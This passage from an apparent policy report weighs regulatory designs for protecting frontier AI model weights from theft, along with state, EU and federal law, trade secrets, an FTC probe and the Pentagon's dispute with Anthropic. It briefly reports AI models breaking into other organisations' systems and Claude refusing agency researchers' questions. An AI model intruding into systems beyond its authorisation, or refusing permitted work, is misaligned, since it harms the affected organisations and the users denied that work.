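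The chemical industry shows a strength and a weakness of flexible requirements. The government set 18 security outcomes, such as deterring theft and controlling access, and let each site decide how to achieve them. A university with dangerous chemicals in one laboratory could therefore secure that building without fencing the whole campus. But the Department of Homeland Security did not update its cybersecurity guidance for more than a decade, and some sites found that it no longer applied to them. AI developers change their systems much faster than chemical plants do, so guidance would become useless to them sooner.

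The Pentagon at first let contractors certify their own cybersecurity. In 2019 auditors found that contractors in a sample did not consistently use basic protections such as multifactor login. The Pentagon now requires many contractors to pass an outside assessment before winning a contract. The health regulator had a similar experience when it began auditing organisations that had assessed themselves. The weakness of self-assessment is probably the study's most useful finding for AI, since developers now mostly vouch for their own security.

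The electricity industry began with voluntary standards, which some companies did not fully follow. After a series of blackouts, including the grid's largest, in 2003, Congress gave the industry's standards body the power to penalise companies. But regulators in the study usually start by giving an organisation a deadline to fix the problem, and save punishment for serious, repeated or wilful failures.

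### Standards enforced by government

A hypothetical company shows how the four designs differ. It has annual revenue of $3 billion and trained its model with 3 × 10^26 operations. Two federal agencies use the model to sort personnel records. In April, the company's engineers copy the weights to a test server to compare two kinds of chip, then forget to delete the copy. About 200 employees can reach the server with only a password, though nobody has stolen the copy.

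In the strictest design, Congress would give the Commerce Department's testing centre the power to set security standards for powerful general-purpose models. Developers would fall into tiers by how much computing they used in training. Those in the top tier, which starts at 10^26 operations, would have to defend themselves against foreign states. The government would approve their security plans, send inspectors to check whether staff follow them, and have official testers attack their networks. These developers would also have to report serious incidents within 72 hours.

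The testers find the forgotten copy in June. The regulator gives the company 30 days to delete it and fix the procedure that allowed it. If the company does so, it pays nothing. If it refuses, the study's example of a fine for a critical violation starts at $10 million and grows by $5 million a day, with total fines capped at perhaps 2% of annual revenue. The cap here is $60 million, which the fine reaches after:

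($60 million − $10 million) ÷ $5 million = 10 days

Deleting a file costs almost nothing, so the $60 million fine is more than enough to make the company do it. But the fine would not persuade the company to buy the $300 million security measure in the earlier illustration, because paying the fine would be cheaper. The regulator's stronger power is to suspend training or deployment until the company complies.

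Mitch and colleagues rate this design high for security and compliance but low for limiting costs to industry. One weakness is that it measures risk by the amount of computing power used in training. A developer with better research methods could train an equally capable model with less computing power and be placed in a lower tier, even though a spy would especially want those methods.

### Authorisation for federal use

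In the second design, the White House budget office would use purchasing rules to require AI developers to obtain a security authorisation before selling to federal agencies. This would be quicker than passing a law, but a developer that did not want government customers could ignore it.

The company sends the government a security plan and chooses an accredited assessor to test its security. An authorisation might last two years, during which the company scans its systems and reports incidents. If the assessor visited in February, before the engineers made the copy, the next full audit could be well over a year away. A scan might flag the weak login but miss that the server held model weights. If someone found the copy and the company failed to act, the government could suspend its authorisation, which would stop new federal work, or revoke it. The company would risk losing revenue from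 federal agencies, which is worth $90 million a year, or 3% of its total.

The required protection depends on what the agencies use the model for, which produces odd results. This company handles personnel records, so it would need only the equivalent of RAND's SL1 to SL3, even if its model would be very useful to a foreign hacker. A company whose model analysed Top Secret intelligence would need SL5, a level that RAND had concluded a year earlier was not yet possible.

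This design would extend FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal use. FedRAMP has struggled to keep up with applications, and some agencies have used unapproved services instead of waiting. The study gives the design a medium rating on security, compliance and keeping industry's costs down.

### Industry certification

Developers could also create their own standards body, with committees to write requirements, approve auditors and settle disputes. Government officials could attend but not vote. The company in the example would join voluntarily and agree to follow the rules. It would register its model, assess itself and then undergo an independent audit. If the company left the copy on the server after the auditor found it, the body could withdraw the company's certificate and publish the failure.

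The industry body would know more than most regulators about how developers work, but it would have little power over a company willing to leave. Certificates can also mislead. Mitch and colleagues cite tests in which some of the scanning tools that payment-card companies rely on missed known flaws, so businesses with serious weaknesses could still get certificates.

The study argues that even industry-run schemes for electricity and payment cards rely on government-authorised powers. That is true of electricity but doubtful for payment cards, because card networks can impose penalties through contracts and a shop that cannot take cards loses customers. An AI scheme would need similar leverage, perhaps from cloud providers or large customers that refused to deal with uncertified developers. It might also face legal trouble. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord,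 Executive Orders* (2026) warns that the accord's promise of regular meetings to set standards may raise antitrust concerns, and reports that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

### Self-regulation with government help

In the last design, the company decides how to protect its weights and asks for help if it wants any. Officials might share intelligence, test its network or help to vet staff, as under the president's memorandum. No one is required to look for the forgotten copy, and the company faces no penalty for leaving it there. If the company had asked the NSA for a test in May, it would probably have found the copy sooner than under any of the other designs. This arrangement could work very well for a careful company, but the country would also depend on other companies being careful.

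| Design | Who is covered | Who checks | Consequence of failure | Security | Compliance | Sparing industry costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government standards | All developers of high-risk models | Government inspectors and testers | Repair deadline, fines, suspension of work | High | High | Low |
| Federal authorisation | Developers whose models agencies use | Accredited assessor and government office | Repair plan, loss of federal work | Medium | Medium | Medium |
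| Industry certification | Developers that join | Accredited auditor and industry committee | Repair plan, loss of certificate, publicity | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
| Self-regulation with help | Nobody is bound | The company, or officials it invites | None | Low | Low | High |

### How much weight the ratings can bear

The ratings are judgements. Mitch and colleagues give reasons for each one but no scoring method, and they had no data on security outcomes to test the ratings against. The ratings are also slightly inconsistent. Mitch and colleagues write in the summary that industry certification does well at limiting the burden on companies, but they call that burden "moderate" in a later table.

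The high score for compliance under government standards is the easiest to doubt. The health regulator also had legal powers, yet it found widespread failures when it checked. The score is justified only if the regulator has enough staff and continuing political support, but Congress let the chemical-security programme expire in 2023.

The study's preference for broad coverage seems well founded, because a foreign service may need only one of several similar models. Suppose three developers have equally good models, and each faces a 20% chance of theft in a year. If the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one is:

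1 − 0.8^3 ≈ 49%

A security scheme that halves the risk at all three developers cuts this to about 27%. If one developer stays out, the figure is 35%, which is optimistic because a spy who can choose will target that developer.

### State laws

California's SB 53 is closest to self-regulation, with a penalty for companies that break their own rules. Its main duties, as given in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. These developers must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised changes or transfers. The law does not define that phrase, which most naturally means weights the developer has not published, including those of a commercial chatbot.

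The law sets no minimum level of protection. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, the bill only requires developers to explain their approach. If the invented company had promised to keep its weights only on protected servers, the forgotten copy would break that promise, and the state's attorney general could seek up to $1 million. If it had promised only "appropriate safeguards", the case would be much harder to win. A company's lawyers therefore have a reason to keep the framework vague.

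California's reporting duty also misses most espionage because, under AGORA's text, a developer must report the theft of weights only if it results in death or injury. The report is normally due within 15 days of discovering the incident. The law's whistleblower section is broader, protecting employees who handle serious risks if they tell the authorities that a developer is breaking the law, including by ignoring its own framework.

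New York originally planned something stricter. Americans for Responsible Innovation praised the state's RAISE bill in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) for requiring reasonable cybersecurity protections, and argued that federal agencies should be able to set and enforce standards. The governor signed the bill on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and Davis Polk says the amendments brought it closer to California's law. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The amending text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeals and replaces the original article.

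The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The shorter deadline would help with espionage only if the law's definition of an incident includes thefts that have not yet hurt anyone. At least a specialised body, a new office in the state's financial regulator, will enforce parts of the law. But MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says the final version dropped outside audits and reduced the fines.

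Illinois goes further on verification with SB 315, which requires safety audits from 2028 and so moves the state closer to the first design. An auditor who checks whether a developer keeps its published promises should also check the ones about security. But the audits could easily concentrate on how models behave, as most current evaluations do.

### European and federal law

The European Union's AI Act is closer to government-enforced standards. It requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to provide adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. A model is presumed to be in this category if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The requirement covers American companies that offer such models in Europe. It has applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later.

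The Commission published a code of practice in July 2025 that developers can sign to help show that they comply. Under its safety and security chapter, developers should protect against insiders and outside attackers other than states, and consider any other attackers they expect. This is close to RAND's SL3. The measures include encryption, a register of every device that holds unreleased weights, background checks on people who could reach the weights, and outside security reviews. A developer may use other methods if they achieve the same aims. The invented company would have trouble justifying its forgotten copy, since the test server should have been on the register.

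The European code also treats theft of a model's weights as an incident in its own right. A signatory should send a first report within five days of such a theft or another serious cybersecurity breach. The Commission can fine a developer that breaks the Act up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the invented company, 3% is $90 million, compared with California's $1 million per violation. However, the Commission has no inspectors who regularly visit developers, so it will depend heavily on what developers tell it.

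The main federal statutory duty in the United States comes from the Pentagon's role as a customer. The defence authorisation act for 2026, signed on 18 December 2025, requires the department to write cyber and physical security requirements for the AI it buys and to apply them through contracts. They must address insider threats, tampering and theft. This is a military version of the second design and has the same gap, since it does not bind developers that avoid Pentagon work. The intelligence part of the act also requires the NSA's AI Security Center to write guidance on defending advanced AI from theft and sabotage by hostile states, but developers do not have to follow that guidance.

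Congress is also considering the FRONTIER Act, which Crowell & Moring says would cover internal risk management, corporate governance and independent evaluation. Its effect on security would depend on whether the evaluators must test how well a developer protects its weights.

### The case for compulsory state-grade security

Arnold argues that the government should treat the most advanced AI developers as strategic sites, like private nuclear facilities or bioweapons laboratories. He writes that asking commercial companies to defend themselves against a foreign state is "a recipe for failure". In his view, stealing American research might help China reach human-level AI first, which could give it lasting military and economic superiority that prosecuting spies afterwards would not undo.

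He also thinks the work has to start early. Secure data centres and supply chains take years to build, while models improve within months. If a government waits for proof that a model is dangerous, nobody will be able to protect it in time. Some attacks also need unusual defences. He cites a report describing how hackers could work out the structure of a small AI model from the electricity its hardware used.

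Arnold would leave low-risk models unregulated and require safety tests and protection of sensitive secrets for a middle group. Developers of the riskiest models would need staff with security clearances and data centres that the government audits. He would assign models to tiers partly by their abilities, such as making decisions on their own or planning strategically. This is a better measure than the amount of computing used in training, though officials would find it harder to apply. He presents the cost as a joint investment, in which federal partnerships also strengthen the companies financially.

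Arnold thinks transparency laws are inadequate for this purpose. This seems right, since a company can accurately report its weak security and still be easy to steal from.

### The case for leaving it to firms

Supporters of a voluntary approach point out that AI companies have spent billions on their models and do not want them stolen. These companies also have money and expertise that many regulated businesses lack, and several have published security frameworks without a federal law requiring them. Mitch and colleagues acknowledge that industry leadership could encourage companies to take responsibility for security, whereas government rules may lead them to do only what is required.

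The broader argument is that speed is a form of security. If the United States stays ahead, China has less chance to overtake it, and a stolen model is soon out of date. Strict rules could slow American developers but not their Chinese competitors, and could shut out small companies that can't afford compliance staff. Vice President JD Vance made a similar argument in Paris in February 2025, warning that too much regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. In the same speech he promised to protect American AI from theft. Supporters of this view can take espionage seriously and still think rules are a poor way to prevent it.

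The government has itself lost sensitive personnel records and hacking tools, so a company might reasonably ask why the government's security methods should become compulsory.

### How harmful would a theft be?

Mitch and colleagues say there is little precedent for judging how much harm poor security at an AI company could cause, so the choice of regime may depend on how policymakers perceive the risk. They contrast concern about catastrophic misuse with the view of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who called such fears "preposterously ridiculous".

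No publicly known theft of a frontier model's weights has led to a disaster. The closest precedent is probably the WannaCry attack, in which attackers using a stolen NSA tool disrupted hospitals that had no connection with the theft. But a model is harder to run than a finished hacking tool and may be less useful for any one attack.

Unreleased models and research methods are the more valuable targets, so it would make sense to apply the strictest rules to particular models and discoveries rather than to whole companies.

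### Are market incentives enough?

The experience of other industries fits the argument about underinvestment fairly well. Payment-card companies built a common security scheme without an act of Congress, partly because fraud cost them money. The federal government regulated security at chemical plants because an attack could kill people living nearby. The theft of an AI model could harm both its developer and the public, so developers will probably invest in some security, but less than the country needs.

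Mitch and colleagues report that former employees of AI companies have described a relaxed attitude to safety and security. Former employees may have grievances, but these accounts are consistent with outsiders' estimates of modest security levels. They also found that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft drew on different standards in their published frameworks. This makes it hard for customers and investors to identify and reward the safest company, though it does not prove that any of the three is careless.

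### How much does security slow research?

No one seems to have measured how much security measures hinder a frontier AI developer. Small defence contractors say that security rules keep some of them out of government work, but they have far fewer staff and much less money than a frontier developer. Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, including limits on how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights, and has released many models since. This suggests that moderate security doesn't cripple a developer, though Anthropic might have moved faster without it.

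A rough calculation shows what a measurement would need to establish. Suppose new controls cost every researcher 20 minutes of an eight-hour day, and research slows in proportion:

20 ÷ 480 × 365 ≈ 15 days a year

Suppose also that a theft would give a foreign competitor the equivalent of 180 days of progress. The controls protect the developer's lead if they reduce the yearly chance of theft by more than:

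15 ÷ 180 ≈ 8 percentage points

Computing power often limits research more than staff time does, so the true delay could be shorter. But researchers could lose much more than 20 minutes a day if isolating a network kept them from using outside software. The calculation also covers only the race with the competitor. If a thief could use the model to attack hospitals or banks, a smaller reduction in the chance of theft would justify the same delay.

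### Can the government do the job?

The record in other industries is mixed, but part of it does not apply to AI. The health regulator failed partly because it had a million organisations to watch. An AI regulator with the same 60 investigators would have ten for each of six developers. Mitch and colleagues argue more generally that a small industry allows closer and more tailored oversight. This advantage would shrink if the rules also covered hundreds of less advanced developers.

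Writing the rules may be harder than staffing the inspections. The study compared 126 measures from RAND's security levels with five existing sets of standards and guidance, and found that several measures, including ways to monitor how software uses the weights, had no detailed standard. NIST could help fill the gaps, but its usual consultations are slow. It has begun a pilot project to produce early drafts faster, which risks standardizing a method before anyone knows whether it works.

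The government could start by enforcing well-understood measures, such as limiting who can copy the weights, before a complete SL5 standard exists. It could check these measures with test attacks. But officials would need to be able to update the rules quickly, or a developer might spend its security budget on meeting outdated requirements.

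## Commercial secrecy

To check or improve an AI company's security, officials have to see information that its competitors would pay a lot for. American law is fairly good at stopping officials from publishing this information, but it does much less to stop one part of the government from using what a company told another part when it asked for help.

### How a company can lose a trade secret

Federal law defines a trade secret as information that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret and that is valuable because other people do not know it and cannot easily discover it by proper means. An unpublished training method would normally qualify, as would the weights of an unreleased model or a record of failed experiments. Unlike a patent, a trade secret has no expiry date, but its protection ends once competitors know the information.

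Information can remain a trade secret after a company shows it to an official who has a duty to keep it confidential. The company's legal protection depends on the terms under which it shares the information. In a 1984 case about pesticide data that Monsanto had given to the Environmental Protection Agency, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, so the government may have to pay if it takes them. But Monsanto could claim only for data it had submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the law promised confidentiality. It had submitted later data knowing that the agency might use or disclose them.

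An AI company should therefore get the promise in writing before it shares any files. Careless sharing could also hurt the company in a later lawsuit against a thief, who could argue that letting any visiting official browse the research meant the company had not taken reasonable measures to protect it.

### What can go wrong

The simplest danger is a leak. An Internal Revenue Service contractor gave journalists the tax records of Donald Trump and thousands of other wealthy people, and in 2024 a judge sentenced the contractor to five years in prison.

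Hackers can also steal a company's secrets from the government. In January 2024, hackers broke into the CISA system that held chemical plants' security plans. CISA found no evidence that they had copied anything, but warned the plants that the hackers might have seen their plans.

An official may later join a competitor. Even if he takes no documents, knowing which of two research approaches failed could save his new employer months of work. The risk is high in AI because there are few frontier developers and they pay far more than the government does.

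Finally, officials may use the information for a purpose the company did not agree to, such as bargaining over a contract, delaying a model or bringing a case. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, so an official who knew about an unannounced breach there could profit by selling them. Federal law forbids this, but enforcing it depends on somebody noticing the trade. Most other uses are harder to prevent because officials may be acting lawfully and may sincerely think they are serving the public.

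### The Trade Secrets Act

The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose confidential business information they learned at work, unless another law authorises the disclosure. Offenders lose their jobs and can be imprisoned for up to a year.

The act gives an AI company weak protection. Prosecutions are very rare, and the Supreme Court decided in 1979 that companies cannot sue under the act. A company can ask a court to block a planned release that would violate it, but only if the company learns of the plan in time. The act also covers few contractors, and its wording seems to exclude people who have left the government, though the company could still sue a former official under ordinary trade-secret law. If it sued the government itself, it would usually have to claim compensation for taken property or a broken contract.

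The act's largest gap is that it forbids disclosure but barely addresses use. If an NSA employee who tests a company's network shares what they learned with a colleague who assesses models, and both have an official reason to know, the employee has probably not committed an offence.

### Freedom-of-information requests

Anyone can ask a federal agency for its records under the Freedom of Information Act. The act's fourth exemption lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In 2019 the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and the government has promised to do so too. The Court left open whether the promise is always necessary, which is another reason for developers to get one. Agencies must generally warn a company before releasing its information, so that the company can object.

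This exemption covers only information the government obtained from someone outside the government. A list of file names in a government test report probably qualifies, but the testers' own conclusion that the company's security is poor may not. The agency might be able to withhold that conclusion for another reason, such as that it is classified.

The exemption also does not let agencies withhold records from Congress, whose members may publish what they learn. Congress can also request information directly from the company. Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’* reports that the president has told federal contractors to notify the White House of such requests and work with it in handling them. This may reduce leaks from Congress, but it gives the White House another chance to see what a company discloses.

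### The 2015 information-sharing act

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 offers the best protection of the three laws, though for a narrower kind of information. It covers "cyber threat indicators", such as the address of a hacker's server or a description of the software flaw the hacker used. A company that shares these properly gets four main benefits:

- **Liability.** Nobody can successfully sue the company for sharing them. It must first remove personal details unrelated to the threat and, in most cases, send them to the government through the Department of Homeland Security's system.
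- **Secrecy.** The company keeps its trade-secret rights, and the indicators are exempt from freedom-of-information requests.
- **Regulation.** Federal and state agencies may not use the indicators to regulate the company's lawful activities or take enforcement action over them. They may use them to help write cybersecurity rules.
- **Antitrust.** Competitors may exchange indicators and help one another against attacks. This would not protect an agreement on prices, or one to slow down research.

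The word "lawful" weakens the rule on enforcement, because a regulator could argue that the company's poor security was itself illegal. The act may also fit distillation badly, because its definition of a threat excludes conduct that only violates a consumer terms-of-service agreement. A campaign using 20,000 fraudulent accounts probably goes well beyond that, but a cautious lawyer might still hesitate to rely on the act. Mitch and colleagues recommended that Congress clarify that the act protects AI developers and covers vulnerabilities specific to AI.

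As of early December 2026, the act was due to expire on 11 December. Its original expiry date was in September 2025. It lapsed during that autumn's government shutdown and again in early 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). Industry groups told Congress that Gold Eagle, the Treasury's clearinghouse for software flaws, also depends on the act.

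A provision in the House's defence bill would extend the act through 2035 and add a definition of AI (MeriTalk, *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the act, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on free speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). On 3 December the Senate's majority leader began moving a bill that would carry temporary government funding and perhaps the defence bill (Richman, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill*, 2026). The bill's text was not yet public, so nobody outside the negotiations could be sure it would renew the act.

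Information that companies share before the law lapses stays protected. But a company that discovered a break-in on 12 December would not want its lawyers to spend the first day working out whether the law was still in force.

### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer-protection law. On 30 September 2026, a senior official confirmed that the FTC was investigating AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, for unfair or deceptive conduct and possible harm to consumers (ABC News, *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). Two weeks later, the FTC sent both companies subpoenas, which it confirmed to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

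The FTC's subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic each run to more than 50 pages and ask for records of safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The FTC also plans to question senior executives under oath. It has good reason to investigate, since both companies' models had broken into other organisations' systems. But a security agency would need some of the same records to help the companies.

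In a hypothetical case, a developer tells customers that two people must approve every copy of its model weights. Someone turns that check off in August, and in October hackers use the gap to copy part of an unreleased model. The security chief wants to call CISA the same night, but the company's lawyer worries that a written account of the mistake would help the FTC show that the company deceived its customers.

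| What the company could share | Does the 2015 act protect it? | Could the FTC demand the company's own copy? |
|---|---|---|
| Address of the hackers' server | Yes | Yes, though it reveals little about the company |
| Description of the flaw they used | Yes | Yes |
| Memo admitting that the check had been off since August | Probably only the parts that describe the attack | Yes, unless legal privilege covers it |
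| Full list of people who can copy the weights | Probably not | Yes, if relevant to the investigation |

The act protects the information the company shares, but the FTC can demand the company's own records of the same facts. The lawyer is therefore partly wrong, because the access logs would show the missing approvals whether or not anyone called CISA. Still, calling CISA could add a written confession to the evidence and could alert the FTC to a breach it did not know about.

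Hiding a breach can be worse for a company than reporting it. In 2016 hackers stole data on millions of Uber's customers and drivers while the FTC was investigating an earlier breach there. Uber's security chief hid the new breach, and in 2022 a jury convicted him of obstructing the investigation and concealing a crime. A company under investigation has good reason to report a breach, but it also has good reason to let its lawyers edit the report for a week, even though CISA needs it within hours.

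The FTC's investigation does not show that candour with a security agency has hurt any AI company. The investigation reportedly concerns how models behave, whereas the theft of a model's weights may not harm consumers. No public evidence shows that the FTC has used anything a developer told the NSA or CISA in confidence. However, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson and Emil Michael are both vice chairs of the Super Intelligence Force, and Michael is building the force's system for reporting incidents. Anthropic and OpenAI would be right to ask whether Ferguson's investigators could read the companies' incident reports.

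Ferguson has also suggested that developers should be liable if AI agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests hack someone. This has considerable merit, because if reporting an incident gave a company immunity, it could neglect its security and confess whenever something went wrong. The law could avoid this by preventing the report from being used as evidence against the company while still holding the company liable for its conduct, although investigators would then have to find the evidence themselves.

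An FTC case could also impose a kind of compliance monitor on a developer that had avoided monitors to protect its secrets. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of the general ban on unfair or deceptive conduct, so it often settles for an order the company must obey. In data-security cases, these orders commonly require an independent assessment every two years for 20 years.

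### Keeping helpers apart from enforcers

Aviation faced this problem in the 1970s. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early and hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake six weeks before, but United had warned only its own pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then asked pilots to report such errors, but many were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences.

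NASA, which has no power over pilots, has collected safety reports from them since 1976. It removes the names and passes on the lessons. The FAA may not use the reports to punish anyone unless they concern accidents or crimes. It can still pursue a violation it learns about in another way, but a pilot who filed a report within ten days usually escapes the penalty if the mistake was accidental. NASA has received about two million reports and says it has never revealed a reporter's identity.

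Britain assigns cybersecurity support and enforcement to separate bodies, but reports are not anonymous. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helps organisations that suffer attacks, while the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) can fine those that failed to protect personal data. Under a 2023 agreement, the NCSC will not pass on what an organisation told it in confidence without first seeking its consent. The ICO says it may reduce a fine if the organisation worked with the NCSC.

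Separation has drawbacks. Because NASA removes the names, nobody can check a year later whether a particular airline fixed the problem. A regulator may never learn of a danger it could have stopped, and two agencies need two sets of experts. The British agreement is a better model for AI, because anonymity would not work with so few frontier developers. If a report described the theft of an unreleased model that was good at breaking encryption, most people in the industry could guess whose model it was.

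### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government also buys AI models, and a contract dispute can affect a company's other dealings with it. In the winter of 2025–26, talks between the Pentagon and Anthropic collapsed over how the armed forces could use Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use it for every lawful purpose, while Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label the government normally applies to firms linked to foreign adversaries. The label allows the Pentagon to keep Anthropic's products out of its own work and its contractors' work.

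The Pentagon argues that it cannot depend on a supplier that decides which lawful operations to support. If a model refused an order during a battle, soldiers could die. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Michael, who told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms also ruled out weapons development and battlefield management, which much of the Pentagon's supply chain exists to provide. Elected governments also have a better claim than a company's executives to decide how to use military force.

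Anthropic replies that the government punished it for keeping limited restrictions in its contract and for speaking publicly about them. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company also says that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress requires. The Pentagon could have stopped buying Claude without applying the label, but military contractors might then have kept using Claude, so the label did serve a purpose. It is harder to see why the Pentagon could not hear Anthropic's objections first, since it kept using the company's models in the Iran war after the talks failed.

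The Pentagon relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designation under each in a different court. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation under one law, whose definition concerns sabotage by an "adversary". She also found that the Pentagon had violated the First Amendment out of "a desire to make a public example" of the company. Her permanent injunction does not cover the designation under the other law.

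On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law behind it covers risks from "any person", and according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority held that it does not require a hostile motive. The majority accepted that the Pentagon had not followed the required procedure but called the error harmless. The dissenting judge thought that this law, too, required malice.

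The two courts can both be right about the definitions, but they disagree about motive. Lin found retaliation, while the majority in Washington concluded on largely the same record that the order came about because Anthropic refused a contract term.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. That is a small number of cases to base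 a forecast on. The court does not seem to have announced a decision by early December, and the designation remained in force.

### What the dispute suggests about trust

Some of the evidence against Anthropic came from its ordinary work with the government. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the appeals court relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and on Anthropic's statement that a possible operation would break its terms. Anthropic later resolved the refusals, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), and the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate its government model after delivery. Another developer might decide to tell officials less about what its model will not do. This would be bad for the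 armed forces, which need to know a model's limits before relying on it.

The NSA, which offers developers security help, is part of the Pentagon, so a company in a dispute with the Pentagon might worry about what the NSA's testers would report to their superiors. Anthropic still told the NSA about its encryption discoveries while the lawsuits continued. In May, Michael himself described the company's Mythos model as "a separate national security moment" that the whole government was handling. A company and the government can evidently cooperate on an urgent danger during a bitter dispute, at least when both need to.

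No public evidence shows that the Pentagon used any information Anthropic had shared in order to get security help. The dispute is better evidence about the risks of having the government as a customer. Officials also have reason to be wary, because they built Claude into their work before learning how firmly Anthropic would insist on its limits.

### Remedies

**Inspection on company premises**, with only a short report leaving the building, mainly reduces the risk that company secrets will be stolen from the government. It also reduces exposure to freedom-of-information requests, which generally do not cover records that an agency never took. It does not limit what officials remember. It can also make a test less realistic, because the NSA may not want to bring its most secret tools into a private building.

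Limits on copying and use make a company's files less likely to leak or be used for purposes other than monitoring and security support. An agreement could name everyone allowed to read a file and bar them from using it for enforcement, contract negotiations or release decisions, except when the company refuses to fix a serious flaw. A log would show who had opened the file. These limits should be in a binding contract, because companies cannot enforce the president's orders. Federal record-keeping rules may prevent an agency from destroying its copies on request, so it is safer for the agency not to make copies.

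**Cooling-off periods** reduce the risk from officials who join competitors. Existing ethics rules mostly restrict former officials from lobbying the government or, in some cases, working for contractors whose contracts they handled. They do not generally stop someone who inspected one AI developer from joining another. How long the period should last depends on how quickly the secrets lose their value. If that value halves every six months, the share left after one year and after two years is:

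0.5^2 = 25%

0.5^4 ≈ 6%

A one-year ban on joining a competitor would therefore leave a former monitor with quite a lot to sell, while a two-year ban would remove most of it. Neither would be long enough to protect a discovery about encryption that stays useful for a decade. Longer bans also make it harder to hire monitors, so the government or the company may have to pay former monitors until the ban ends. California refuses to enforce most contracts that stop people from joining a competitor, so a federal law would be more reliable than a promise in a monitor's contract.

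**A separate agency for support** reduces the risk that a request for help becomes evidence for a regulator. CISA is a better candidate than the NSA because it has no general power to regulate AI developers or decide on their releases. But CISA has lost many of its staff and knows less than the NSA about foreign intelligence services. The NSA could instead keep its support team apart from the people who assess models. This would be cheaper and could start sooner, but a company could not check whether the two teams were talking to each other. An outside inspector with access to the NSA's logs could check this and report any breach to both the company and the NSA.

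## Openness and public accountability

Rules that protect a company's secrets inside the government can also hide what officials do. If a test report never leaves the developer's building, competitors cannot read it, and neither can journalists, customers or most members of Congress. How much a security measure reduces openness depends on the measure and the kind of openness.

### Four kinds of openness

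People use the word "openness" for at least four things that security measures can affect:

- **Published research:** papers and talks that explain how to build, train or test models.
- **Downloadable weights:** files that let anyone run and modify a model on their own computers.
- **Public reporting of risks and incidents:** what a model can do, and what has gone wrong with it.
- **Public knowledge of the government's conduct:** what officials ask of companies, under which rules, and what they decide.

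A developer can be open in some ways and not in others. It might publish a model's weights without explaining how it trained the model, or publish a long safety report on a model whose weights it keeps private.

A hardware limit on how fast data can leave a building protects the weights without reducing the other three kinds of openness. Researchers can still publish papers, the company can still announce a break-in, and the government can say that it paid for the device. The same is true of requiring two people to approve every copy of the weights, and of most of the basic measures on RAND's list.

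Moving a project into a classified facility, as Arnold's proposal for the riskiest models might require, reduces openness. People with access to the most sensitive intelligence usually sign an agreement to submit anything they write about it for official review. Researchers on the project would need permission to publish, the government could classify an accident there, and the public might never learn that the project existed. That may be justified for a particular model, but it is a lot of openness to give up to protect one file.

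Some secrecy does not protect weights. When officials told CAISI in June 2026 to stop publishing its assessments of models, the public lost a source of information about risks, and the weights became no harder to steal. Hindustan Times notes that CAISI, as a civilian agency, had been able to share findings with outside researchers, and that analysts thought this was unlikely to continue if security agencies gained more control. The best argument for the instruction is that detailed reports on a model's strengths could help attackers choose their tools, but CAISI could have left out those details.

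### The dispute over cryptography papers

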